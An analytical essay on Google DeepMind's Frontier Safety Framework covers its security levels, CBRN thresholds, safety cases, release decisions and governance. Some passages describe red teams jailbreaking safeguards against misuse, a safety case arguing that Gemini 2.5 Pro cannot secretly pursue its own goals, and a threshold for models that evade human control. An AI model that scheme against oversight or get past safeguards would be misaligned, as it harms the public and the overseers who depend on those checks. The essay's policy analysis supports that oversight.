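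An example with invented numbers shows when the claim is true. If two companies have equally dangerous models and weak security, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights each year, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls to about 22 percent, so acting alone still helps a lot. If both do so, it falls to 4 percent. With six such companies, however, one acting alone reduces the chance that at least one loses its weights only from 74 to 68 percent. The benefit would be smaller still if thieves went for the weakest target.

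The company's claim is therefore stronger when many developers have similar models. The claim is weakest, and relying on the parity clause is hardest to justify, when Google is ahead, because then nobody can steal an equivalent model from another developer.

### The CBRN threshold in four versions

The four questions about trigger, action, evidence and exceptions give different answers for each version of the CBRN commitment.

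| Version | Trigger | Action on security | Evidence for the public | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A model significantly helps amateurs develop known biological threats, or experts develop new ones | A response plan, with no set level | No undertaking to publish | None, as there is no rule |
| 2.0 | A model significantly helps a low-resourced actor and substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event | SL2 | No undertaking to publish | Similar models without demonstrated harm; open release; rivals' conduct |
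| 3.0 | A model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale" | SL2, or security the company judges adequate | No undertaking to publish | Parity; weaker security on similar public models; open release |
| 3.1 | Same as 3.0 | SL2+, or security the company judges adequate | No undertaking to publish | Same as 3.0, plus mitigations already in place |

The trigger was clearest in version 2.0. Outsiders can picture a mass-casualty event, and experts could argue about whether a model made one much easier to cause. Since version 3.0 the trigger has also covered actors with medium resources, but it now depends on unlisted "reference scenarios" and the undefined word "severe". A biologist outside Google who tested the model would not be able to say with confidence that it had reached the CCL.

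Google DeepMind specified no action until version 2.0, which named a security level and was the largest single improvement. In version 3.1, it raised the level but also wrote that it may wait until a model reaches the capability level to decide on the specific measures, based on the threats at the time. It can therefore name the level years before choosing the measures.

The answer on evidence has hardly changed. Since version 2.0, the company has said it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That would not cover a model whose security the company had judged adequate under one of the exceptions, because the company would consider the risk mitigated.

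An outsider with only these texts could rarely show a violation. Under version 2.0, the company would have had to announce that a model had reached the CBRN CCL, reveal that its security was below SL2, and cite no exception. Since version 3.0, even that would not be enough, because the company meets the condition if it finds its own security adequate.

### What is known about Google's actual security

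Google DeepMind does not say in the framework which RAND level its security has reached. It says that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels, that it applies state-of-the-art measures through Google's Secure AI Framework (a general scheme for protecting AI systems), and that testers regularly try to break into Google's infrastructure. None of these statements corresponds to a RAND level. The *Security* talk's estimate that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 was not specific to Google.

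Outsiders can learn a little more from the public record of attacks. RAND names Google among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In Operation Aurora, which the press reported in 2010, hackers used targeted phishing messages to steal trade secrets from leading American companies, including Google. The attack shows that a large security budget does not guarantee protection, but it is too old to be much evidence of how well Google protects Gemini's weights.

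Outsiders can't tell whether the move to level 2+ changed anything inside Google. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported the new recommendation and found that version 3.1 was still the newest version on the company's list in late September. Google may have raised its security, as the headline says, by setting up new insider-risk teams in April 2026, or it may have described teams it already had.

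In a separate study of how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, RAND identified compliance verification as one of four elements critical to success, alongside leadership with the capacity to act, security requirements and means of enforcement. Google DeepMind could provide verification without helping attackers by letting an independent auditor inspect its systems and publish one sentence stating which RAND level they meet. Auditors would need a common list of measures to check so that their findings are comparable, and RAND's benchmarks are the obvious place to start.

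## How to check a deployment safeguard

Google DeepMind had no public scale like RAND's for deployment safeguards. In version 2.0 it replaced its four deployment levels with a process, explaining that these safeguards take more trial and error than security does and depend more on the particular CCL. To check a deployment safeguard, an outsider has to judge whether the company followed the process and how good its argument was.

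### The process in version 2.0

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind undertook to go through three steps with every model that reaches a misuse CCL:

1. Staff build safeguards against the dangerous ability, assess how well they hold up, and write a safety case. They repeat this as often as they need to.
2. A governance body inside the company reviews the safety case for each CCL the model has reached. The model goes into "general availability" only if that body finds the safety case adequate.
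3. After the release, staff update the safety case through red-teaming and fresh analysis of the threats, and may change the safeguards as well.

The company explained in a footnote that it had derived the process from old deployment level 2, under which it would set a target for its safeguards and release a model only after showing that they met it. It wrote that the process "extends naturally" to the risks that old level 3 was meant for, where nobody should be able to access the dangerous capability, and that it was "worth applying to all CCLs".

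The point about level 3 makes sense because staff can write a safety case for any degree of protection. They can argue that there will be only a few successful misuses a year if that would be tolerable, but they have to argue that there will almost certainly be none if a single one could be catastrophic. With the old table, though, the company could have assigned level 3 to a CCL in advance, and readers would have known how strict it meant to be. In version 2.0, it did not specify how strong the argument has to be for any CCL.

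Version 2.0's coverage of every misuse CCL was a clear improvement. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind might have given some CCLs only level 1. Since version 2.0, it has had to write an argument and get internal approval before release.

However, the company no longer mentioned a target set in advance or required a red team to attack the safeguards before release. It promised red-teaming after release, but before release it mentioned only "assurance evaluations and threat modeling research". Those evaluations probably include red-teaming, but the company could omit it without breaking its commitments.

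In the earlier invented example of a model that helps with cyberattacks, the company decided before testing that fewer than ten of 10,000 attempts a year may succeed. Under version 2.0, staff could still set the limit first. They could also test first, find that the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, and then argue that a hundred successful attacks a year is an appropriate level of risk. If the governance body agreed, the company would have followed the process either way.

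### What changed in versions 3.0 and 3.1

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined general availability as public release for production use, without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. A public test version that anyone could sign up for might have fallen outside this definition. In version 3.0, the company required approval before any external deployment, meaning any release outside Google.

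In version 3.1, Google DeepMind made an exception for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It may skip the capability tests for these releases if it finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a CCL. This seems reasonable, because the company still needs a safety case that assumes the model has reached one.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the process to large-scale internal use of models at the machine learning research CCLs. Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk", so the process now covers even a handful of employees who use such a model to build security infrastructure. For internal use at the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, though, the company asks for less than it did at old level 2. In version 3.1 it concluded that its ordinary background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by employees.

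Version 3.0 also lists more example safeguards: further safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses), and finding and patching jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The company wrote that its safeguards "may include" these, so none is compulsory.

The company listed five factors that a safety case "could" take into account:

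- how far the safeguards reduce the risk
- how likely and how harmful misuse would be, including if the model improves or the safeguards fail
- how widely the company releases the model
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have tried to misuse such models, and with what results.

Version 3.0's example for the safeguards factor was a test result suggesting that the risk is "substantially lower" than for the same model without safeguards. That is a weak standard, since a model can be much safer than its unprotected version and still be too dangerous to release. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind changed the example to evidence that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards.

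Version 3.1 also made a residual risk assessment central to the process. Staff carry one out for every model that reaches a TCL or a CCL, and add a full safety case only at a CCL. This brings models that reach only a TCL, the lower threshold, into the process for the first time.

| | Old level 2 (version 1.0) | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | None assigned | Models at a misuse CCL, including research CCLs | Models at a misuse or research CCL | Models at a CCL or TCL |
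| Standard | A robustness target set before release | An adequate safety case | An adequate safety case | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at a CCL |
| Red team before release | Required | Not mentioned | Given as an example of a test | Given as an example of a test |
| Releases that need approval | Deployment | General availability | External deployment, and large-scale internal use at research CCLs | External deployment, and high-risk internal use at research CCLs and the stealth TCL |
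| Safety case after release | Not mentioned | "Will be updated" | "May be updated" if monitoring shows a need | "May be updated" as a result of monitoring |

### How a safety case works

When Google DeepMind defined "safety case" in version 2.0, it referred readers to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The paper describes four components of a safety case. The objective is what the developer has to show, for instance that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the developer has met it. The evidence supports those claims. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and with which safeguards.

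A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise, and a list of good practices the developer followed is not enough. The method spread in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had previously shown that a design was safe by following set rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to think through the safety of the whole system.

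The easiest way to argue that an AI model is safe is an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. Once a model has reached a CCL, the company can no longer use this argument for that ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that versions 3.0 and 3.1 cite for examples of safeguards, describes the alternative as a control safety case, which relies on measures that keep people from misusing the ability. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting such arguments, and that the stakes would be higher by the time they needed them.

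Buhl and colleagues also described the safety case as a living document. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the model's abilities and must write a new safety case once that margin is used up. Google DeepMind sets no expiry date of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, similarly argues that research on whether AI systems share their developers' goals rarely treats the safety case as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life.

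### A worked example

Google DeepMind's framework includes no sample safety case for misuse, but researchers have published one for an imaginary company. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) supposes that an AI assistant without safeguards could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

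The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold T, which the company could express as expected deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its own policies, the risk along that path stays below T.
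- The safeguards will stay in place.

Most of the work goes into supporting the claim about the path. The company has to show that its tests are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it, that its estimate for a month ahead is below T, and that it can fix a problem within a month of noticing it.

The imaginary company uses refusal training, filters on questions and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates that patch known weaknesses. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the path. Each member of a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfill them, while the company records the time this takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). The main test leaves out account bans because they would slow the red team and make the results erratic.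 Instead, whenever a ban would have happened, the company adds the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which it estimates in a separate test.

The result measures the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Attackers can get past most safeguards eventually, so the company asks whether this takes so long that the assistant is no longer much use to them.

To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues used what they call an uplift model. The yearly risk is

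R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The company calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

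The safeguards change p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days. The model therefore sets

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

so that novices get the same help as before, but later, and more of them give up first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty novices a year make an attempt and each stops after 60 days. In that time, each has a 1 percent chance of success without an assistant and a 10 percent chance with an unprotected one. With only 30 days of work, an unprotected assistant would give them a 3 percent chance. Suppose also that the red team needs 30 days to get past the safeguards for the requests a novice would make in 30 days of work. A novice with 60 days then spends 30 of them getting past the safeguards and has 30 left for the work, which gives a 3 percent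 chance of success.

The expected number of successes per year is 0.2 without an assistant (20 × 0.01), 2 with the unprotected assistant (20 × 0.10), and 0.6 with the protected assistant (20 × 0.03). The safeguards cut the uplift from 1.8 successes a year to 0.4. If the company had set T at 0.5, it could release the assistant.

After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, so the red team keeps working and also searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk crossed the threshold three months later, because novices need time to complete an attempt. The company's one-month limit for fixing the problem, or restricting access if it can't, was therefore short enough.

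### Where the example is weak

Clymer and colleagues called their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They said some of its assumptions are false, though they thought a company could make all of them cautious. In the invented example, if forty novices a year make an attempt instead of twenty, the uplift doubles to 0.8 and the company should not have released the assistant. Google DeepMind has the same difficulty with real models, and in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro it called its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

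Much of the evidence the argument rests on is expert judgment about whether the requests are representative, whether the assistant could add serious risk along any other path, and whether the numbers in the model are cautious enough. A reviewer would need to know who these experts were and what they had seen.

The method also suits only some threats. If an attacker needs just a few requests, or can cause the harm within days, a month is too long to respond. If there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write a representative set of requests. This could be a problem for Google's cyber CCL, because there are many ways to attack a computer system. In such cases, a company could test with tasks that are especially easy to get help with, assuming that someone who fails at those will fail at the rest.

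The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the least support. Apart from the company's own policies, the evidence for it is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That depends on how well the company protects the model weights, and Google may settle for any security it judges adequate.

Despite these weaknesses, the imaginary company commits to more than Google does. It sets the threshold before the tests, has a red team attack the safeguards, releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and gives itself a deadline for fixing problems. Google DeepMind could therefore have kept the target and the red team when it adopted safety cases for every CCL. Under version 3.1, staff could write a safety case like this one or a much thinner one.

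If harm is too uncertain to set a numerical threshold for it, the company could base the target on red-team effort instead. It might decide in advance that no red-team member should be able to get useful answers to more than a tenth of the requests within 100 hours.

### Can outsiders check a safety case they cannot read?

An outsider who asks about trigger, action, evidence and exceptions gets a fairly good answer about the action, which is whether a governance body approved the safety case before the release. Evidence is harder to get, because no version of the framework commits Google DeepMind to publishing its misuse safety cases or the decisions on them. As with security, its aim of informing governments would not apply once it had judged the safeguards adequate. Its website refers readers to its safety reports for evaluation results and mitigation plans, but it could publish both without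 the argument that connects them.

Buhl and colleagues accepted that safety cases make it harder than rules do for third parties to see whether a reviewer did the job properly. Rules are usually public, short and clear, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret.

They reply that a safety case requires a company to show how much its safeguards reduce the risk, so it can't pass by installing something ineffective. A rule that requires a filter is easy to check, but a company can comply by installing one that hardly works. Buhl and colleagues noted that jailbreaks had so far got past refusal training easily.

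This is a good argument against old level 1, which mostly called for the usual industry safeguards, but not for dropping the target at old level 2, which also required the company to demonstrate an effect. A demonstration only convinces people who can see it, and Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to share their safety cases and have third parties review them. They also reported that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, that practitioners mostly think they do, and that critics say they create a false sense of assurance.

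One review shows what outsiders can do when they have the text. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for a different danger, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. They praised the company for setting out its argument clearly and making its tests public, and then found several problems:

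- The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
- The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model or had written it only as research.
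- The argument relied on the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the support for this was a short comparison with human employees.

To challenge that premise, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also cited a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, though this is below their own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a single harmful change, but not that a saboteur would escape notice.

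The review also bears on the reply about demonstrated effects, because a company can demonstrate an effect in its own tests and still be wrong about what happens in actual use. Barrett and colleagues judged that the company's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. They could point this out only because they had the company's argument as well as its results. They added that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field, and that publishing safety cases should become standard.

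Publishing a misuse safety case in full would be riskier, because it might reveal which attacks came closest to working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone is not enough because many key details should stay confidential, and it proposes giving independent auditors secure access to them. Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers at least state that secret evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

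A company can also publish a summary. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time promised public summaries of its capability and safeguard reports when it deployed a model. Google's pledge at the Seoul summit was looser. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised to be publicly transparent about how it carries out safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. A summary that gave the target, the date staff set it and the red team's overall result would probably reveal little to an attacker.

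Timing would still be a problem. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's full-time work for one round of review, and their paper came out in April 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, outside reviewers can find mistakes in time for a later model's safety case, but not in time to affect the release of the model they are reviewing.

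## How the release decision is made

Outside reviewers work too slowly to affect a release, so the outcome depends on whether Google itself finds a model's risk acceptable. The field had no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk (METR, 2025), so Google wrote its own conditions for acceptable risk in version 3.0 of the framework and revised them in version 3.1.

### When a model's risk is acceptable

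In version 3.1, Google DeepMind sets different conditions depending on which level a model has reached:

- No CCL or TCL: the risk is acceptable, and the company may develop the model further and release it.
- A misuse CCL or the CBRN TCL: before any external release, deployment mitigations must have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. Security must reach the recommended level, or one that the company otherwise judges adequate, and this also applies to further development.
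- A machine learning research CCL: the same conditions apply, but the one on deployment mitigations also covers high-risk internal use.
- The TCL for stealth and situational awareness: the company can accept the risk because of its safeguards, or because it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. It must also judge its security adequate.

The conditions for accepting risk from stealth are new. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind still considered its approach to models that might undermine human control exploratory, and it set no conditions for accepting their risk.

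A model that falls just short of every level needs no safety case, because the company reasons that it should be unable to contribute substantially to serious harm. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL below the CCL, so under these conditions a model that almost reaches one of those CCLs gets the same treatment as one that is nowhere near it. The company may already have drawn up a response plan for the model that is close, however, and says that it applies ordinary safeguards to all its models. Much depends on whether staff find that a model has reached a CCL, and the company does not explain what it does when its tests leave that question open.

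Once a model has reached a capability level, the release decision depends on what counts as "acceptable" risk. In version 3.0, the company wanted safeguards to reduce the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", which is almost circular. In version 3.1, it changed this to "an acceptable level", which is clearer but no more exact.

In both versions of the framework, the company acknowledged that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wrote that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The company can therefore consider a safeguard's effect on innovation when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but readers can't tell how much weight it gives that effect.

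The company deserves credit for this admission, since any estimate of misuse rests partly on guesses. But a company can decide in advance which result would stop a release, even when its estimates are uncertain.

### Ten attacks a year

An invented example shows the difference an advance limit makes. Suppose a Google model has reached the cyber CCL. The company expects 2,000 serious misuse attempts a year and estimates from its tests that 0.5 percent would succeed. It would then expect 10 successful attacks a year (2,000 × 0.005).

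Suppose also that the company decided before the tests to accept at most 5 successful attempts. Deployment level 2 of version 1.0 described this kind of limit, with the goal of keeping incidents below "a prespecified amount". The model fails, and everyone who knows the limit knows that it isn't ready. The company can improve the safeguards until only 0.25 percent of attempts succeed (2,000 × 0.0025 = 5), or it can restrict access until it expects only 1,000 attempts.

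Without a limit, reviewers have to decide whether the figure of 10 is acceptable. Google DeepMind lists four considerations in its conditions for misuse, and each could change whether 10 seems acceptable.

The effect of the safeguards comes first on the list. If 30 percent of attempts would succeed on an unprotected version of the model, the safeguards have cut the number of attacks from 600 to 10. That is a large reduction, but the reviewers have to decide about the 10 attacks that remain.

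The scope of the release can change the number of successes. If only a few security firms vetted by Google could use the model, there might be 100 attempts a year and one success every two years, with the same safeguards. This lower rate is a sound reason to accept the risk as long as access stays narrow. A later public release would bring attempts back up to 2,000.

The company also considers past incidents. It wrote that safeguards would need to be stronger if the data suggest that people often try to misuse models at the same level, and could be weaker if such attempts seem rare. If the records showed only 400 attempts a year on similar models, the reviewers might expect 2 successes instead of 10. But the records are thinnest for the newest abilities, because few models have had them for long. They also leave out attackers nobody noticed, so a low count could mean little misuse or poor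 monitoring.

Finally, the reviewers may consider how easily people can misuse rival models. Suppose a competitor's public model is just as good at cyberattacks, and 10 percent of attempts to misuse it succeed. The same 2,000 attempts on that model would lead to 200 attacks. The reviewers may accept 10 attacks from their own model because that number is small by comparison. In both versions, the company wrote that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the "marginal risk" of its own release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, is likely low.

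Google DeepMind does not rank these considerations or say whether one of them can outweigh the rest. Reviewers could either accept or reject 10 attacks and still follow the process. If the figure of 10 leaked, an outsider who knew about the limit of 5 could show that the company had broken its word by releasing the model. Without the limit, the outsider could only argue that 10 seems high.

For the machine learning research CCLs, the company considers the model's own tendencies instead of rival models. This makes sense because part of the danger comes from Google using the model in its own laboratory, and a rival's model does not make that use safer.

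### Why count what rivals allow?

There is a good case for weighing marginal risk. Suppose the 2,000 attackers in the example already use the rival's model and succeed 200 times a year. If Google releases its better-protected model and half of them switch to it, the expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.1 + 1,000 × 0.005, or 105. The release would cut attacks almost in half, yet Google could not have made it under the limit of 5. If no attacker switches, Google's model adds no attacks. Delaying the release also keeps the model from people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

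The limit leads to the wrong result here because the company applies it to the 2,000 attempts it forecast for its own model and ignores the attacks that no longer happen on the rival's model.

Google DeepMind similarly argues that security works only if the whole field adopts it. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0, calls this a collective-action problem.

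The argument is weaker if Google's model attracts new attackers. If people who never used the rival's model make 2,000 attempts with Google's, the total rises from 200 attacks to 210. The 200 attacks made with the rival's model don't make the extra 10 any less harmful.

A competitor's safeguards can also change after Google's release. Suppose the competitor fixes them three months later, so that only 0.25 percent of attempts succeed. Google's model is now twice as easy to misuse, and the reason for accepting its risk no longer applies. In version 3.1, the company says it "may" update its assessments as a result of monitoring after release, but it does not commit to reopening a decision when a competitor improves its safeguards.

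The comparison can also lower the standard for everyone. If a third company's model lets 8 percent of attempts succeed, the company can call its 160 attacks an improvement on 200. If each of the three models drew its own 2,000 attempts, there would be 370 attacks a year, and the second and third companies could both say they had done better than the worst of the three.

Google is at least well placed to make this comparison, because its staff can attack a rival's public model themselves, though they can only guess how well the rival guards its weights. The company's example refers to a "non-Google" model, so Google apparently does not mean to justify a new release by pointing to one of its own older models.

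Reviewers could take rival models into account and still have a limit. For example, the company could decide in advance to accept at most 5 more attacks a year than would happen without the release. It would then have to estimate how many attackers would switch from other models. That is hard, but reviewers who call the marginal risk low are already making that estimate without writing it down.

### When the safeguards are not ready

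Sometimes a model will become dangerous before Google DeepMind has safeguards that reduce its risk enough. The company has handled this situation differently in each version of the framework.

| Version | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Would put on hold", or add protocols | "Would put on hold", or add protocols |
| 2.0 | A hold is possible; general availability needs an approved safety case | A hold is possible |
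| 3.0 | External release needs an approved safety case | Security condition, but no mention of a hold |
| 3.1 | External release needs a finding of acceptable residual risk | Security condition, but no mention of a hold |

The alternative that Google DeepMind allowed itself in version 1.0, adding protocols, could mean running more precise tests for the CCL. This was sensible, because a better test might show that the model was further from the CCL than it seemed. With either course, the company had to ensure that models did not reach CCLs without appropriate security and that it did not deploy models with CCLs without appropriate deployment mitigations. It had not defined "appropriate", but it clearly required the safeguards to come first.

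In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if readily available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve" a hold until adequate ones could be applied, so a plan without a hold would also have complied. The company no longer promised that security would be in place before a model reached a CCL.

Google DeepMind removed the hold from version 3.0 and instead wrote that it believed its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk. In version 3.1 it deleted "reliably". Both sentences express confidence in the process without committing the company to a particular step.

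Dropping the hold did little to weaken control over releases and may have strengthened it. Since version 3.0, the company must approve any external release of a model at a CCL before it takes place, which is a firmer requirement than "may involve". A model with poor safeguards therefore has to wait.

The framework has dropped more from its rules on development. In version 1.0, a lack of security could have stopped training. In version 3.1, security is still a condition for accepting the risk of further development, which implies that the company should stop if the condition fails. But the framework doesn't say that the company would stop, and the company can also judge its existing security adequate. The framework expressly exempts development from the condition on deployment mitigations, so staff may keep making a model more capable before anyone knows how to release it safely.

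Reviewing safeguards after training is defensible for misuse, because a model that nobody outside Google can use does not help criminals unless someone steals it. The greater danger is commercial pressure, because by the time of the review the company has paid for the training and may have planned the launch. That makes it harder to conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

The company has also given itself more time to choose safeguards. In version 3.1, it wrote that it can't always anticipate what will suit future models, so specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". If a new filter takes three months to build and staff begin on the day the model reaches the level, the company must either delay the release or accept weaker protection. Alert thresholds are meant to prevent this by giving earlier warning, but they only help if staff start work then.

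### Which models get a full review

Staff review a model's residual risk only after finding that the model needs such a review. In version 3.1, the company gave itself more discretion over that finding too.

In versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model had set off an alert but was still quite far from the CCL, the response plan might add further tests. Since version 3.1, the plan may move the alert threshold instead.

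Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alert threshold for cyberattacks is 12 out of 20 test tasks. A model solves 13, but experts find that it can't combine the steps into a complete attack, so the company raises the threshold to 17. The next model solves 16 and triggers no alert. The experts may have been right about the first model, and a threshold that triggers alerts too easily is not much use. But if the company reported only that the second model stayed below the threshold, readers would not know that it solved more tasks than a model that crossed the old one.

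In version 3.0 of the framework, the company committed to reassessing a model's risk if a new version of the model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires this only if the company also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The change avoids a full round of tests for every small update, and staff may run lighter tests to confirm that the new version is still below a CCL. But the company now has to judge how an improvement affects risk before deciding whether to do the assessment that would measure that effect.

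Exempting small private releases from the capability assessment also leaves room for judgment. The company restricts these releases to particular outside groups or organizations but does not set a maximum number of users. A release to one organization could reach ten researchers or a whole corporation, and the company decides which counts as small.

### Who decides

Version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework did not specify who would approve a response plan or a release. Version 2.0 said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold, and gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. Version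 2.0 did not specify which of the councils would approve safety cases.

Version 3.0 removed the names of the governance bodies. An "appropriate governance function" now approves the safety case, and in version 3.1 the same unnamed function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It also decides which private releases can go ahead without a capability assessment. The company no longer says that anyone has to approve the response plan, so it does not say who would have to agree to a new alert threshold.

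The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph. The company describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. The company doesn't say who holds any of those responsibilities.

The distinction between the people who assess a model and the people who approve it has become more important since then. In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT, citing Quartz, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that Google was moving its 90-person AI Responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. The team assesses Gemini models for risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was to join Global Affairs, the department that handles government relations, lobbying and public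 policy, by early September.

Several members of the team worried that the move could limit their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said its work would not change and it would keep its computing resources, staff numbers and access to Google DeepMind. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

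Assessors may find it easier to give the laboratory bad news if they don't report to it, but a department that handles Google's relations with governments has its own reasons to prefer favorable findings. Outsiders can't tell how the move affects release decisions, because the company has not said whether the "appropriate governance function" is in Google DeepMind, Global Affairs or somewhere else.

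Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company's assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Such a determination could answer many of these questions if it showed who made it, when, and why. The company does not commit to publishing these determinations.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) called the framework's governance section thin and asked who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The review gives the writer's own opinion, not GovAI's position.

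The reviewer also found outside accountability limited. The company says it may involve external experts "as needed", but not when, in what role or what information they would receive. Anthropic has said that, under certain conditions, it will seek external review of its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk of its models. The reviewer suggested that Google DeepMind could publish similar reports.

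Despite these criticisms, the reviewer considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement. TCLs let the company address risks before they become severe, and the reviewer thought other developers should consider something similar. The reviewer also welcomed Security Level 2+, especially its protection against insiders, and found the risk management process easier to follow than before.

The praise is fair, but the new levels also depend on the weak part of the framework, the wording of its thresholds. The reviewer noted that the two CBRN thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the company does not explain how they differ in practice. Staff therefore have to decide whether a dangerous model needs a full safety case or only a residual risk assessment, and outsiders don't know who those staff are.

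Zvi Mowshowitz, who had wanted firmer plans in 2024, described the same shift across the industry in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), his review of Google's reports on its newest model. He wrote that developers run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thought this works at a company that has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but "utterly fails" where the people in charge only want to appear safe. The three major laboratories' practical decisions had seemed reasonable to him so far, but he said none of them was willing to commit to anything.

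## What Google's reports on Gemini models let an outsider verify

An outsider judging one of Google's release decisions has to rely mostly on what the company publishes about the model. Most Gemini models have a model card, a short overview of how Google designed and tested the model. For some, Google also publishes a much longer report on severe risks. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, has both, and Google flagged more dangers in it than the framework has TCLs. It is therefore the best case for seeing how much a reader can check, but the earlier models show how the reporting began.

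### Alerts before Argon

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. It left out the results that matter most for the framework, those of its dangerous-capability tests, and said that reports on them would follow at regular intervals, one of them soon. According to Fortune, an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

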